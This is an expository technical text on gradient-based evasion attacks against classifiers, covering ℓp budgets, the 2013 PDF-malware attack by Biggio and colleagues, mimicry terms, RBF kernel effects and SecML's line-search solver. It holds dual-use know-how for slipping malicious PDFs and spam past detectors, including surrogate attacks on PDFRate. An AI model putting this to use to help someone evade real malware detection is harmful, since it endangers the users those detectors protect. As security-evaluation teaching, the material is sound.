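# Gradient-based solvers for evasion attacks: line search, sparse and dense updates, discrete features and restarts

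## Evasion as a constrained optimisation problem

An evasion attack changes an input, such as an email, image or file, at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The attacker does not alter the classifier's training data or learned parameters. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the first studies to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few well-chosen words. From 2014 on, others found that changes too faint for a person to see could make deep networks for object recognition mislabel images.

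Early attacks on spam filters first changed the words to which the filter gave the largest weights. A nonlinear classifier has no fixed weight for each feature, but its score often has a gradient. The gradient at a given input is the list of the score's slopes, one for each feature. An attacker can use it to work out which features to raise, which to lower and how much difference each one makes. Evasion then becomes an optimisation problem in which the attacker minimises the classifier's score while limiting how much the input changes.

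### The detector, its score and the constraints

Take a detector with two classes, legitimate and malicious. Its input is a feature vector x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or keyword counts. From x the detector computes a continuous score g(x), the discriminant function, whose sign gives the label. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, use the convention that a negative score means legitimate and any other score means malicious. The attacker starts from a malicious x and looks for a changed version x′ that solves

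minimise g(x′) subject to d(x′, x) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub.

Here d is the distance between the changed input and the original, and d_max is the budget, the largest distance allowed. Many papers write ε for the budget. The second condition, the box constraint, sets a lower and an upper bound on each feature. It can keep pixel values inside their legal range. If both bounds of a feature equal its original value, the attacker cannot change that feature, and Biggio and Roli note that this can keep an attack off the background of a photograph. If only the lower bound equals the original value, the feature can only grow, which suits counts of things that an attacker can add to a file but not safely remove.

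For a linear detector, g(x) = w·x + b, so the gradient is the weight vector w at every point. The gradient varies with x for a neural network or a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel (a classifier that scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples). The chain rule gives the gradient of these models wherever g is smooth.

With more than two classes, a single score no longer settles the label. The classifier computes one score f_l(x) for each class l and picks the highest. If k is the true class, the attacker minimises

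J(x′) = f_k(x′) − max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′),

the score of the true class minus the best rival score. J is the objective, and the label is wrong once J falls below zero. Suppose an image of a cup scores 5 for "cup", 3 for "bowl" and 1 for "vase". The objective is 2. If a change to the pixels moves the scores to 3.5, 4 and 1, the objective is −0.5 and the classifier reports a bowl. The best rival can switch during the search, from bowl to vase for instance, and the objective has a kink wherever two rivals tie. An attacker who insists on one particular wrong label t minimises the best score among the other classes minus f_t. Biggio and Roli state both versions with the signs reversed and maximise. The solutions are the same.

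### Four ways to measure a change

The change to the input is δ = x′ − x. Nearly all papers measure its size with an ℓp norm, (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), or one of two limiting cases: ℓ0, which counts the features that differ, and ℓ∞, which takes the largest single difference. The table applies four of these measures to two changes in a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and to one change in a list of keyword counts.

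| Distance | Definition | All 784 pixels shift by 0.1 | One pixel goes from black to white | Three more of one keyword, one more of another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features that change | 784 | 1 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 2.8 | 1 | 3.16 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

In a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits changing every pixel by 0.1 but forbids changing a single pixel by 1, while an ℓ1 budget of 1 does the reverse. On images, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets lead to dense attacks, which change many features a little and look like a slight blur. Budgets in ℓ0 and ℓ1 lead to sparse attacks, which change few features, possibly by a lot, and look like salt-and-pepper noise. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, so an ℓ0 budget can limit the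 number of changed values or the number of changed pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three values differs.

For keyword counts, the ℓ1 distance is the easiest to interpret. It is the total number of keywords added or removed, which makes it a fair proxy for the attacker's effort. The ℓ0 distance is the number of different keywords affected, however many copies of each are added or removed. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 would let the attacker add one copy of every keyword in the vocabulary, which is rarely a sensible limit.

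None of these distances accurately models what a real attacker can do. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which one best matches human perception. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the ℓp setting highly limited, and observe that for malware the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still works. They keep the setting because it makes robustness a precise quantity, and because a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against less constrained attackers. However, withstanding small ℓp changes does not show that a model would withstand those attackers.

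### Maximum confidence or minimum distance

The problem as stated fixes the budget and asks for the lowest score within it. Biggio and Roli call the result a maximum-confidence attack. A minimum-distance attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to J(x + δ) < 0 and the box constraint.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, treat the two formulations as answers to one trade-off, in which the attacker wants both a small objective and a small change but has to prioritise one. The early work on deep networks used the second formulation. As Carlini and Wagner recount, the constraint "the label must be wrong" proved hard to handle directly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and a loss, and searched for the weight that gave the closest successful input. For the two-class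 case, the method in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) instead takes gradient steps that shorten the distance to the original, and moves the point back into the legitimate region whenever it leaves.

If solvers were exact, the two kinds of attack would give the same result for any budget ε, since some change within ε fools the model exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than ε. Researchers disagree about which is the better test of security. Biggio and colleagues argue that an input that only just crosses the boundary makes a weak attack, because the defender can stop it by shifting the decision threshold slightly. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) add in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that high-confidence inputs are more likely to fool a second model that the attacker has never seen, though they require larger changes.

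Biggio and Roli also object on statistical grounds that minimum-distance inputs support a guarantee only against an average amount of change, not against the worst case. This objection is fair when a study reports only the mean distance, but not when it keeps the distance for every input, because those distances determine the share of inputs that survive at each budget. A maximum-confidence attack, by contrast, covers one budget per run. To find the smallest budget at which it succeeds, the attacker has to repeat it at several budgets, a procedure known as budget search.

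### The steepest direction in each norm

Near the current point a smooth objective is almost linear:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + c·δ,

where c is the gradient of J at x. The best small step is then the δ that makes c·δ = Σ c_i δ_i as negative as possible while ‖δ‖_p stays within ε. Scaled to unit length in the chosen norm, this is the steepest direction. Its form depends on the norm.

Under an ℓ∞ constraint, each feature can change by up to ε independently of the others. The term c_i δ_i reaches its minimum, −ε|c_i|, when δ_i = −ε·sign(c_i). So every feature with a non-zero slope moves by the full ε, and the step depends only on the signs of the gradient. The total drop is ε(|c_1| + |c_2| + …) = ε‖c‖₁.

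Under an ℓ2 constraint, the features share the budget ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives c·δ ≥ −‖c‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the opposite direction to c. The best step is therefore δ = −ε c/‖c‖₂, the negative normalised gradient scaled by ε, which lowers the linear objective by ε‖c‖₂.

Under ℓ1 the features also share the budget, but each unit of change to feature i gives a constant drop of |c_i|. The attacker therefore does best to put the whole budget into the feature with the largest |c_i|, for a total drop of ε·max|c_i| = ε‖c‖_∞. If several features tie for the largest |c_i|, any split among them is equally good, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.

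In each case the drop is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, which is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 budget. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps that the error of this estimate shrinks with the square of the budget ε. A single step is therefore close to the best possible attack when the budget is small, but this is not guaranteed when it is large.

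A linear detector with two features and weights w = (4, −3) shows the difference. The budget is 1, and we ignore the box constraint.

- Under ℓ∞ the step is (−1, +1), and the score falls by 4 + 3 = 7.
- Under ℓ2 the weight vector has length √(16 + 9) = 5, the step is (−0.8, +0.6), and the score falls by 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.
- Under ℓ1 the step is (−1, 0), and the score falls by 4.

If the original score was 4.5, the attack succeeds under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and fails under ℓ1. The minimum distances needed to bring the score to zero are 4.5/7 ≈ 0.64 in ℓ∞, 4.5/5 = 0.9 in ℓ2 and 4.5/4 ≈ 1.13 in ℓ1. Budgets in different norms are not comparable as numbers, because a budget of 1 allows a larger change in ℓ∞ than in the other two norms. The step (−1, +1), which is within that budget in ℓ∞, has length 1.41 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1, and the gap becomes much larger with thousands of features. The smaller distance in ℓ∞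 therefore doesn't show that ℓ∞ attacks are stronger.

The box constraint changes the optimal perturbation if, for example, the first feature starts at 0.4 and cannot go below zero. Under ℓ1 the attacker then uses 0.4 of the budget on that feature and the remaining 0.6 on the second, for a drop of 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4. A solver that ignores the bound when choosing features will keep choosing the first one after it reaches zero and make no progress. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, describe this problem in image attacks and avoid it by letting the solver choose only features that still have room to move.

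An ℓ0 budget has no steepest direction of this kind. It limits how many features change but not by how much, so the linearised objective has no minimum without a box. With a box and a budget of m features, it is best to change the m features with the largest product of slope and available room. When features run from 0 to 1, changing m of them gives an ℓ1 size of at most m, so every change within an ℓ0 budget of m is also within an ℓ1 budget of m. Maini and colleagues use this to argue that ℓ1 attacks are harder to resist than ℓ0 attacks.

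### Projection, local minima and flat regions

For a linear detector, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one well-chosen step solves the problem. For any other model, a linear approximation is accurate only near the current point, so solvers take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. If a step takes the point outside the budget or the box, projection replaces it with the nearest point inside, measured in ℓ2 distance.

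For an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips the change to each feature to the range from −ε to ε. For an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε and keeps its direction. For an ℓ1 budget, it reduces the size of every change by the same amount, setting to zero any that would turn negative, with the amount chosen so that the remaining sizes add up to ε. With a budget of 1, the perturbation (0.9, −0.5) becomes (0.7, −0.3), while (1.2, −0.1) becomes (1, 0). Removing small changes in this way helps keep the attack sparse. Clipping to the box afterwards never breaks the budget, because the original input lies inside the box and clipping can only shrink each change. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, however, projecting and then clipping does not always give the nearest point that satisfies both constraints, and some solvers compute that point exactly.

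Small steps and projection guarantee that the input satisfies the constraints, but the attack can still fail. A nonlinear objective can have local minima, points from which no small permitted step lowers the objective although a better point exists elsewhere. The search stops at such a point even if the classifier still labels the input correctly. A linear objective with a convex budget and box constraints has no such points. For other problems, the usual remedy is a restart, which runs the solver again from another starting point and keeps the best result.

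Flat regions of the input space also hinder the solver, because the objective barely changes there and the gradient is close to zero. Networks that use a sigmoid function to keep their output g between 0 and 1 are prone to this problem. Their gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 and about 0.001 when g is 0.999. The more confidently such a detector classifies an input as malicious, the smaller this factor becomes, and rounding error can reduce the remaining gradient to zero.

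### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires knowing the model's features, classifier type and trained parameters. An attacker without the parameters can train a surrogate of the target. Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker who collects data from the same kind of source as the target's training data, labels it with the target's predictions where these are available, trains a classifier on it and runs the gradient attack against that classifier. The attacker then submits the modified input to the real target, where it may or may not succeed. Demontis and colleagues found that success depends on the size of the target's gradients, how well the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies from one training set to another. Attackers can also use a surrogate against decision trees and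 other models that have no useful gradient.

Most security tests still assume a fully informed attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. A model that withstands every fully informed attacker also withstands less informed ones. Withstanding a surrogate attack doesn't show that a model is secure against fully informed attackers, because the attack may have failed only because the surrogate was a poor copy of the model.

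### The accuracy-against-budget curve

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given budget. Plotted against the budget it gives a curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the ideal curve through the smallest successful change δ*(x) for each input x in a test set D:

ρ*(ε) = (number of inputs in D with ‖δ*(x)‖_p > ε) / (number of inputs in D).

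If the model already misclassifies an input, that input's smallest change is zero. For five inputs with smallest changes of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, robust accuracy is 80% at budget 0 (the ordinary accuracy), 60% at 0.3, 20% at 0.5 and zero from 0.9 onwards.

A single point on this curve can mislead, because one model may hold up better against small changes and another against large ones. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, by their robust accuracy at a range of ℓ2 budgets. Seventeen of the 20 moved by at least five places as the budget varied, which a leaderboard with one fixed budget would not show.

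Defenders draw such curves by attacking their own models. An attack searches for faults deliberately, which is more effective than random testing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. A successful attack proves that the model can be evaded on that input, because anyone can feed it the changed input and see the wrong label, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust there, since the solver may have missed a change that works. Every distance an attack finds is therefore at least as large as the true smallest one, so the measured curve lies on or above the ideal curve and is an upper bound on robustness.

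A lower bound needs a proof that no change within the budget works. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the exact check for an ℓ∞ budget as computationally intractable in general, so the practical way to tighten the estimate is to use stronger attacks. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, shows how loose the bound from attacks can be. It reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built better attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

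The bound also limits what a comparison of two models can prove. To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the model. They reason correctly that more queries can only lower the new model's curve. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it too, so the comparison doesn't prove which model's true curve is lower.

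## The 2013 gradient-descent attack on PDF malware classifiers

Before 2013, the theory of evasion covered only classifiers with simple boundaries. Lowd and Meek showed in 2005 how to evade a linear filter by reconstructing its boundary from the labels it returned. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the result to classifiers that split the input space into two regions, one of which is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). This family includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere.

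Their attacker sees labels but no scores, and starts with one malicious input to disguise and one input that already passes as legitimate. The search keeps two bounds on the size of the smallest successful change: the size of the smallest one found so far, and a size below which every change is certain to fail. Convexity lets each round of a binary search tighten one of the bounds, until the best change found is within a chosen percentage of the minimum. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

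That guarantee no longer holds when neither region is convex, which can easily happen with a neural network or with a support vector machine that uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures similarity as a decreasing function of squared distance. Some researchers thought this complexity protected a classifier. Biggio and Roli describe how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, and got only 0.025% of the malicious samples past it. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence about attacks designed for nonlinear ones.

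Biggio and colleagues, who now included Šrndić and Laskov, followed the gradient of the discriminant function g rather than attempting any inversion. The attacker needs g or a surrogate for it and loses the guarantee of a near-minimal change, but the method works on any classifier whose g is differentiable.

### The algorithm line by line

The attacker supplies the malicious input x⁰, a step size t, the budget d_max and a small tolerance τ (ε in the paper). The function to minimise is F. In the plain version F is simply g, and a second version adds a mimicry term, explained below. Each iteration m has four lines:

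1. Compute the gradient of F at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a distance t in the opposite direction: x^m = x^(m−1) − t·∇F/‖∇F‖.
3. If the new point is further than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the boundary of the allowed region.
4. Stop if F(x^m) − F(x^(m−1)) < τ. Otherwise go back to line 1.

Because line 1 discards the length of the gradient, every step has length t before projection, however steep the slope. A large t soon overshoots a minimum, while a small t requires many gradient computations. Later solvers use line search to avoid this tradeoff.

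Line 4 contains a sign error. Suppose the tolerance τ is 0.01 and a step lowers F from 2.0 to 1.8. The difference is −0.2, which is less than 0.01, so the algorithm stops even though the step made good progress. Any decrease satisfies the test, and the loop continues only when F has risen by at least τ. The correct test is F(x^(m−1)) − F(x^m) < τ, which stops the search when a step lowers F by less than τ.

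The experiments cannot have used the printed version, since one of them ran for 500 iterations. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) repeats the error. It also prints the same test in a second algorithm, which corrupts a classifier's training data. The sign is right in that algorithm because the attacker maximises the objective, and the test may have come from there. Demontis and colleagues later compared the absolute change in the objective with the tolerance, which works for both minimisation and maximisation.

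Even with the sign corrected, the algorithm has a smaller flaw. It returns the point reached by its last step, which may overshoot and raise F. An implementation should instead return the visited point with the lowest F.

### Gradients of three classifiers

The gradient of a linear detector is simply its weight vector w.

For a support vector machine with kernel k and support vectors x_i (its selected training examples), the score is

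g(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b.

The weights α_i are positive, and y_i is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one. The gradient exists whenever the kernel k has one. For the RBF kernel, k(x, x_i) = exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), and

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)(x − x_i).

A step against this gradient moves x away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones. The exponential factor gives nearby support vectors the most weight, and γ controls how fast that weight falls with distance.

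The neural network in the 2013 experiments has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron k computes a_k(x) = σ(v_k·x + b_k), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the sigmoid function. The network adds up the neurons' outputs to get a score z(x) = Σ w_k a_k(x) + b and then applies the sigmoid again, so that g(x) = σ(z(x)) lies between 0 and 1. The threshold between the classes is then a positive number such as 0.5 and not zero, which makes no difference to the gradient. By the chain rule, the slope for feature i is

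∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) · Σ w_k a_k(1 − a_k) v_ki.

The sum is the slope of z. The factor in front comes from the final sigmoid and is the same for every feature.

### The mimicry term

Plain descent on g can stall in a local minimum or a flat region. It can also reach a part of the input space with hardly any training samples. Training constrains g little there, so an attacker using a surrogate may find a point that evades the surrogate but not the target.

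Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate samples:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, x_i)/h).

The sum over n legitimate samples x_i is a kernel density estimate. Each sample contributes a bump of width h, so the total is high where legitimate samples are dense. The weight λ sets how strongly the attack favours these regions, and λ = 0 gives plain gradient descent. Since the slope of the extra term scales with λ/(nh), "Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" recommends choosing λ so that this ratio is comparable to the range of g. In the PDF experiments, n was at most 50 and h was 10, so λ was set to 500.

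For an ℓ1 distance, the gradient of each kernel term depends on the signs of the differences between x and x_i. The printed formula uses the differences themselves, a slip that would give too much weight to features where x and x_i are far apart.

A test on handwritten digits shows the effect. The attack had to modify an image of a "3" so that a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images would classify it as a "7". The ℓ1 constraint limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, and each step changed the image by 10 levels. With λ = 0, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, although it barely resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

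The mimicry term forces the attacker to make more changes, because the search no longer follows the steepest path on g and must travel farther to reach the same score. The 2014 chapter adds that the search may skip sparsely populated regions where g is already negative, and so miss an easy evasion when only small changes are allowed. Mimicry is pointless against a fully known linear detector, because plain descent has no local minima to escape.

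### Steps for whole-number features

Keyword counts are whole numbers, and a step of length t along the gradient usually ends between them. The attacker could evaluate F at every feasible neighbour of the current point and take the best, but this costs one query per neighbour. Biggio and colleagues instead use the gradient to rank the neighbours and choose the one whose direction is best aligned with descent:

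x′ = the neighbour u that maximises −(u − x)·∇F(x)/‖u − x‖.

Biggio and colleagues print this formula in the 2014 chapter without the minus sign, which would select the neighbour that raises the objective fastest.

If neighbours differ by one unit of one feature, the rule picks the feature with the steepest usable slope. This is the coordinate-wise update suited to an ℓ1 budget. For example, if F has gradient (0.8, −0.5, −0.2) with respect to three keyword counts that can only increase, the attacker raises the second count. The first has a steeper slope, but lowering F through it would mean removing a keyword.

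Based on the gradient, that step should lower F by 0.5. If F is curved, a step of a whole unit can overshoot the minimum and leave F higher than before, so the attacker accepts the neighbour only if F falls, and otherwise tries the next-best feature. This check takes one evaluation of F per candidate, far fewer than probing the whole neighbourhood.

### The PDF experiment

Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious PDF files from a public archive called Contagio and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They made five random splits of the files, each with 500 for training and 500 for testing, and averaged the results. Each feature was the number of times a particular keyword occurred in a file. They used about 100 keywords per run and capped each count at 100 to limit the influence of outliers.

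The attack could only increase keyword counts, and the ℓ1 budget d_max, which capped the number of added keywords, ranged from 0 to 50. Each detector's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. The false negative rate, the share of malicious samples the detector let through, was then measured at that threshold.

The 2013 paper tested two attackers. One knew the trained detector completely. The other knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on only 100 samples labelled by the target detector.

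Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough for the fully informed attacker to evade linear support vector machines, whatever the regularisation strength. Because a linear classifier's gradient is constant, the attack raised one keyword until it hit the cap, then moved on to the next. This greedy procedure is optimal for a linear score with unit steps and an ℓ1 budget, so the measured curve shows the exact robustness, not just an upper bound. The RBF machines could also be evaded, but this took more changes. The neural networks appeared much more robust than either.

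The surrogate attacks succeeded only slightly less often than those with full knowledge. Using the true labels instead of the targets' predictions gave similar results, because the targets classified almost every test file correctly.

Adding the mimicry term made the linear SVMs harder to evade, as expected from the slower path. It let the fully informed attacker do significantly better against the RBF SVM with γ = 1, where plain descent had been getting stuck. The neural networks' false negative rate rose even more, for both attackers.

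The mimicry term seems to have worked mainly by helping the attack escape flat regions and local minima, since the clear gains came where plain descent had stalled. The results give less support to the argument that mimicry keeps the attack where a surrogate is reliable. If that were its main benefit, it should have helped most when the attacker had only a surrogate, but the 2014 chapter reports no significant improvement for surrogate attacks on RBF machines.

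In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov later used the attack with its density term against PDFRate, an online service that scored PDF files with 1,000 decision trees. Because PDFRate has no gradient, they trained support vector machines as surrogates and attacked those. All 100 malicious test samples ended up far on the benign side of the surrogates' boundary. On PDFRate itself, the median score fell from nearly 100% malicious to between 29% and 34%, and at least three quarters of the samples scored below 50%.

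The attack worked even with a surrogate that classified only 61% of PDFRate's own training files correctly. It also beat a simpler attack that copied feature values from a legitimate file, when both had the same information. Šrndić and Laskov did not report results for descent without the density term, so how much the term contributed to the attack's success is unknown.

### Why the neural networks seemed robust

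Biggio and colleagues attributed the networks' resistance to flat regions far from the boundary, where, for most malicious samples, descent stopped after a few iterations or never started. They did not conclude that the networks were secure, and the mimicry runs showed that many of the same samples could evade them.

A small gradient doesn't fully explain the stall, though, because line 1 of the algorithm rescales every gradient to length 1. The network's gradient is

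∇g = g(1 − g)∇z,

where z is the score before the final sigmoid. The factor g(1 − g) is a positive number that shrinks all slopes equally. Once the gradient has unit length, the factor cancels, and the direction is exactly that of ∇z. In exact arithmetic, then, flatness caused by the final sigmoid cannot slow the steps down or turn them aside.

It can still end the search in two ways. One is through the stopping test. Suppose a step lowers z from 10 to 9. The output g falls from 0.99995 to 0.99988, a decrease of less than 0.0001, so an algorithm with a tolerance of 0.001 stops. Nine more steps of the same size would have brought z to 0 and g to 0.5.

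The other is rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, g becomes exactly 1 once z exceeds about 37, so the computed gradient is zero in every feature and has no direction to rescale. The discrete step is also affected, because no neighbour appears to lower an objective that the computer has rounded to 1.

Without mimicry, the attacker can avoid both problems by descending on z instead of g. The sigmoid is increasing, so z falls exactly when g falls, and a threshold on g corresponds to a threshold on z. At each point, the unit direction, the best-aligned neighbour and the decision to accept it are the same for z as for g. The attack therefore follows the same path, but the final sigmoid no longer causes it to stop early. The tolerance has to suit the scale of z.

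Some networks can still be hard to evade by descent on z. The hidden neurons also have sigmoids, whose factors a_k(1 − a_k) appear in ∇z and differ from neuron to neuron. If these factors are all close to zero, z is flat too. Descent on z can also still get stuck in any real local minima of g, because z has them in the same places. Biggio and colleagues report no run on z, so their experiment does not show how many samples plain descent would have got past the networks, and it does not support ranking the networks above the support vector machines.

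Using g and using z are no longer equivalent once the mimicry term is added. Where g is flat, its gradient is tiny, so the density term almost entirely determines the direction and moves the input towards legitimate samples. Replacing g with z would restore the detector's influence and change the path, and λ would need adjusting.

### Kernel width and the RBF machines

An RBF machine's score can also be flat, even though it has no final sigmoid to remove. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied how the flatness depends on γ. A larger γ makes the kernel narrower and the score less smooth. They trained two-class machines on pairs of handwritten digits and counted an attack as successful if gradient descent changed the label within 30 steps. The table gives some of their results for the digits 1 and 2.

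| γ | Accuracy without attack | Success, 1 into 2 | Success, 2 into 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The attack's success rate drops sharply within a narrow range of γ, while the classifier's accuracy barely changes. The regularisation setting also differs in the last row, but Han and Rubinstein found that it had much less effect. The change was more gradual for email, where the success rate for disguising spam fell from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100. Attacks on linear SVMs always succeeded on the digits.

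Changing γ can even reverse the direction of descent, as an example with one feature shows. The input starts at 0, with a support vector of its own class at 1 and one of the other class at 2. Both vectors have equal weight, and b is 0. Up to a common factor, the nearer vector pushes the input left with strength e^(−γ) and the farther one pulls it right with strength 2e^(−4γ). The two balance at γ = (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.23. Below this value, the pull is stronger and the input moves right until it crosses the boundary at 1.5. If γ is larger, the input moves left, away from both vectors, and the score approaches zero but never changes sign.

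With many features, the same thing happens in the gap between the classes. If the kernel is narrow compared with the gap, an input moves away from its own class without being influenced by the other. Han and Rubinstein propose a warning sign that can be computed without running an attack, which is the share of support vectors whose nearest support vector of the opposite class lies within 2/√γ. For attacks that turn 1s into 2s, this share tracks the success rate well. At γ = 0.125, the share is 35.0% and the success rate is 36.3%. The share is less reliable elsewhere. In one case on a second set of digits, from US postal envelopes, 98.3% of the support vectors met the condition but only 8.0% of attacks succeeded.

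Han and Rubinstein suggest choosing γ to make RBF machines more robust against this attack, but their experiments with all ten digits show that this would give little protection against a better attack. At γ = 0.5, descent on the current class's score f_i succeeded on about 24% of the inputs. Descent on f_i / f_j, where f_j is the highest score among the other classes, succeeded on 100%.

The reason lies in the gradient of the quotient, which for positive scores points in the direction of

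∇f_i − (f_i/f_j)∇f_j.

While the true class leads, f_i/f_j is greater than 1, so the rival class's gradient gets the larger weight and descent moves the input towards that class. The difference f_i − f_j gives both gradients equal weight. Han and Rubinstein argue that descent on the difference fails for the same reasons as descent on f_i alone, but report no success rates for it.

If the rival's score is negative, a step that lowers the quotient raises both scores, including the one the attacker wants to reduce. This happened on the postal digits, where success rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%. The method is useless with two classes, because one score is always the negative of the other and the quotient is always −1.

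The quotient method therefore does not directly refute the low success rates in the two-class table. One way to test them is to use the mimicry term, since the attacker chooses its width h independently of γ and can make it wide enough to reach across the gap. Another is to also start from a random sample of the opposite class, projected into the allowed region, as Demontis and colleagues do for nonlinear classifiers.

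## The line-search solver in the SecML library

The 2013 attack moves a fixed distance t at every step, and a good value of t is hard to know in advance. SecML, an open-source Python library for testing the security of machine-learning models, includes a solver that chooses the distance at each step. Its developers, mostly at the University of Cagliari, released the code in August 2019, about five years into the project (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019, *secml*). They keep the optimisation problem separate from the solver, so a user can replace either without rewriting the other.

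SecML's line-search solver is called PGD-LS, short for projected gradient descent with line search. A line search tries several step lengths along a fixed direction and keeps one that lowers the objective. PGD-LS accepts an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, with or without a box constraint.

### One iteration

In Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_ls*, each iteration works as follows:

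1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1. If its length is practically zero, stop.
2. Set the slope to zero for any feature that is already at a bound and would cross it in this step.
3. Under ℓ1, keep only the feature with the steepest remaining slope. Under ℓ2, keep them all.
4. Try a step of length η, the resolution of the search (0.001 by default). If it breaks the budget, project the result back and use the direction from the current point to the projected one. This makes the attack move along the surface of the budget. If the step breaks only the box, do the same with the box.
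5. Run a line search along the chosen direction.
6. Stop if the objective has changed by less than 0.0001, or after 1,000 iterations. Otherwise start again.

Line 2 keeps an ℓ1 attack from repeatedly choosing the same exhausted feature. Line 6 uses the absolute change, so it avoids the sign error in the 2013 algorithm. The line search never accepts a point with a higher objective, so the last point is also the best one. SecML's fixed-step solver lacks this guarantee, and a January 2020 fix listed in SecML's *CHANGELOG* made that solver return the best point it had found.

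### Choosing the step length

Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.line_search.c_line_search_bisect* allows only step lengths that are whole multiples of η. The first trial step is η unless the user sets a longer one. If a longer first step leaves the allowed region or raises the objective, the search halves the step until it does neither or has shrunk to η.

The search then doubles the step until the objective starts to rise or the point leaves the allowed region. If the objective has a single minimum along the line, the best step length lies between half the last step tried and the full step. Bisection narrows this interval by testing its midpoint and discarding one half. It ends when the two ends are one η apart or when the objective hardly changes between trials. The search then compares both ends with the starting point and keeps whichever of the three points has the lowest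 objective.

Bisection chooses which half of the interval to discard by checking whether the objective is still falling at the midpoint. Orseau and Hutter (2023) explain in *Line Search for Convex Minimization* that bisection normally uses gradients for this check, while golden-section search, the main alternative, uses only function values. SecML's bisection also uses only function values. It evaluates the objective at the midpoint and again a tenth of η further along the line, then checks whether the value has increased.

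The line search computes fewer gradients but needs more evaluations. Suppose the best step has length 0.7 and η is 0.001. The search tries 0.001, doubles it ten times to reach 1.024, then bisects up to nine times. That makes up to 20 trial points, and all but the first need a second evaluation, for a total of up to 39. A solver with a fixed step of 0.1 would cover the same distance with seven gradients. On a neural network, each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, so the fixed-step solver would use 14 queries and the line search up to 41.

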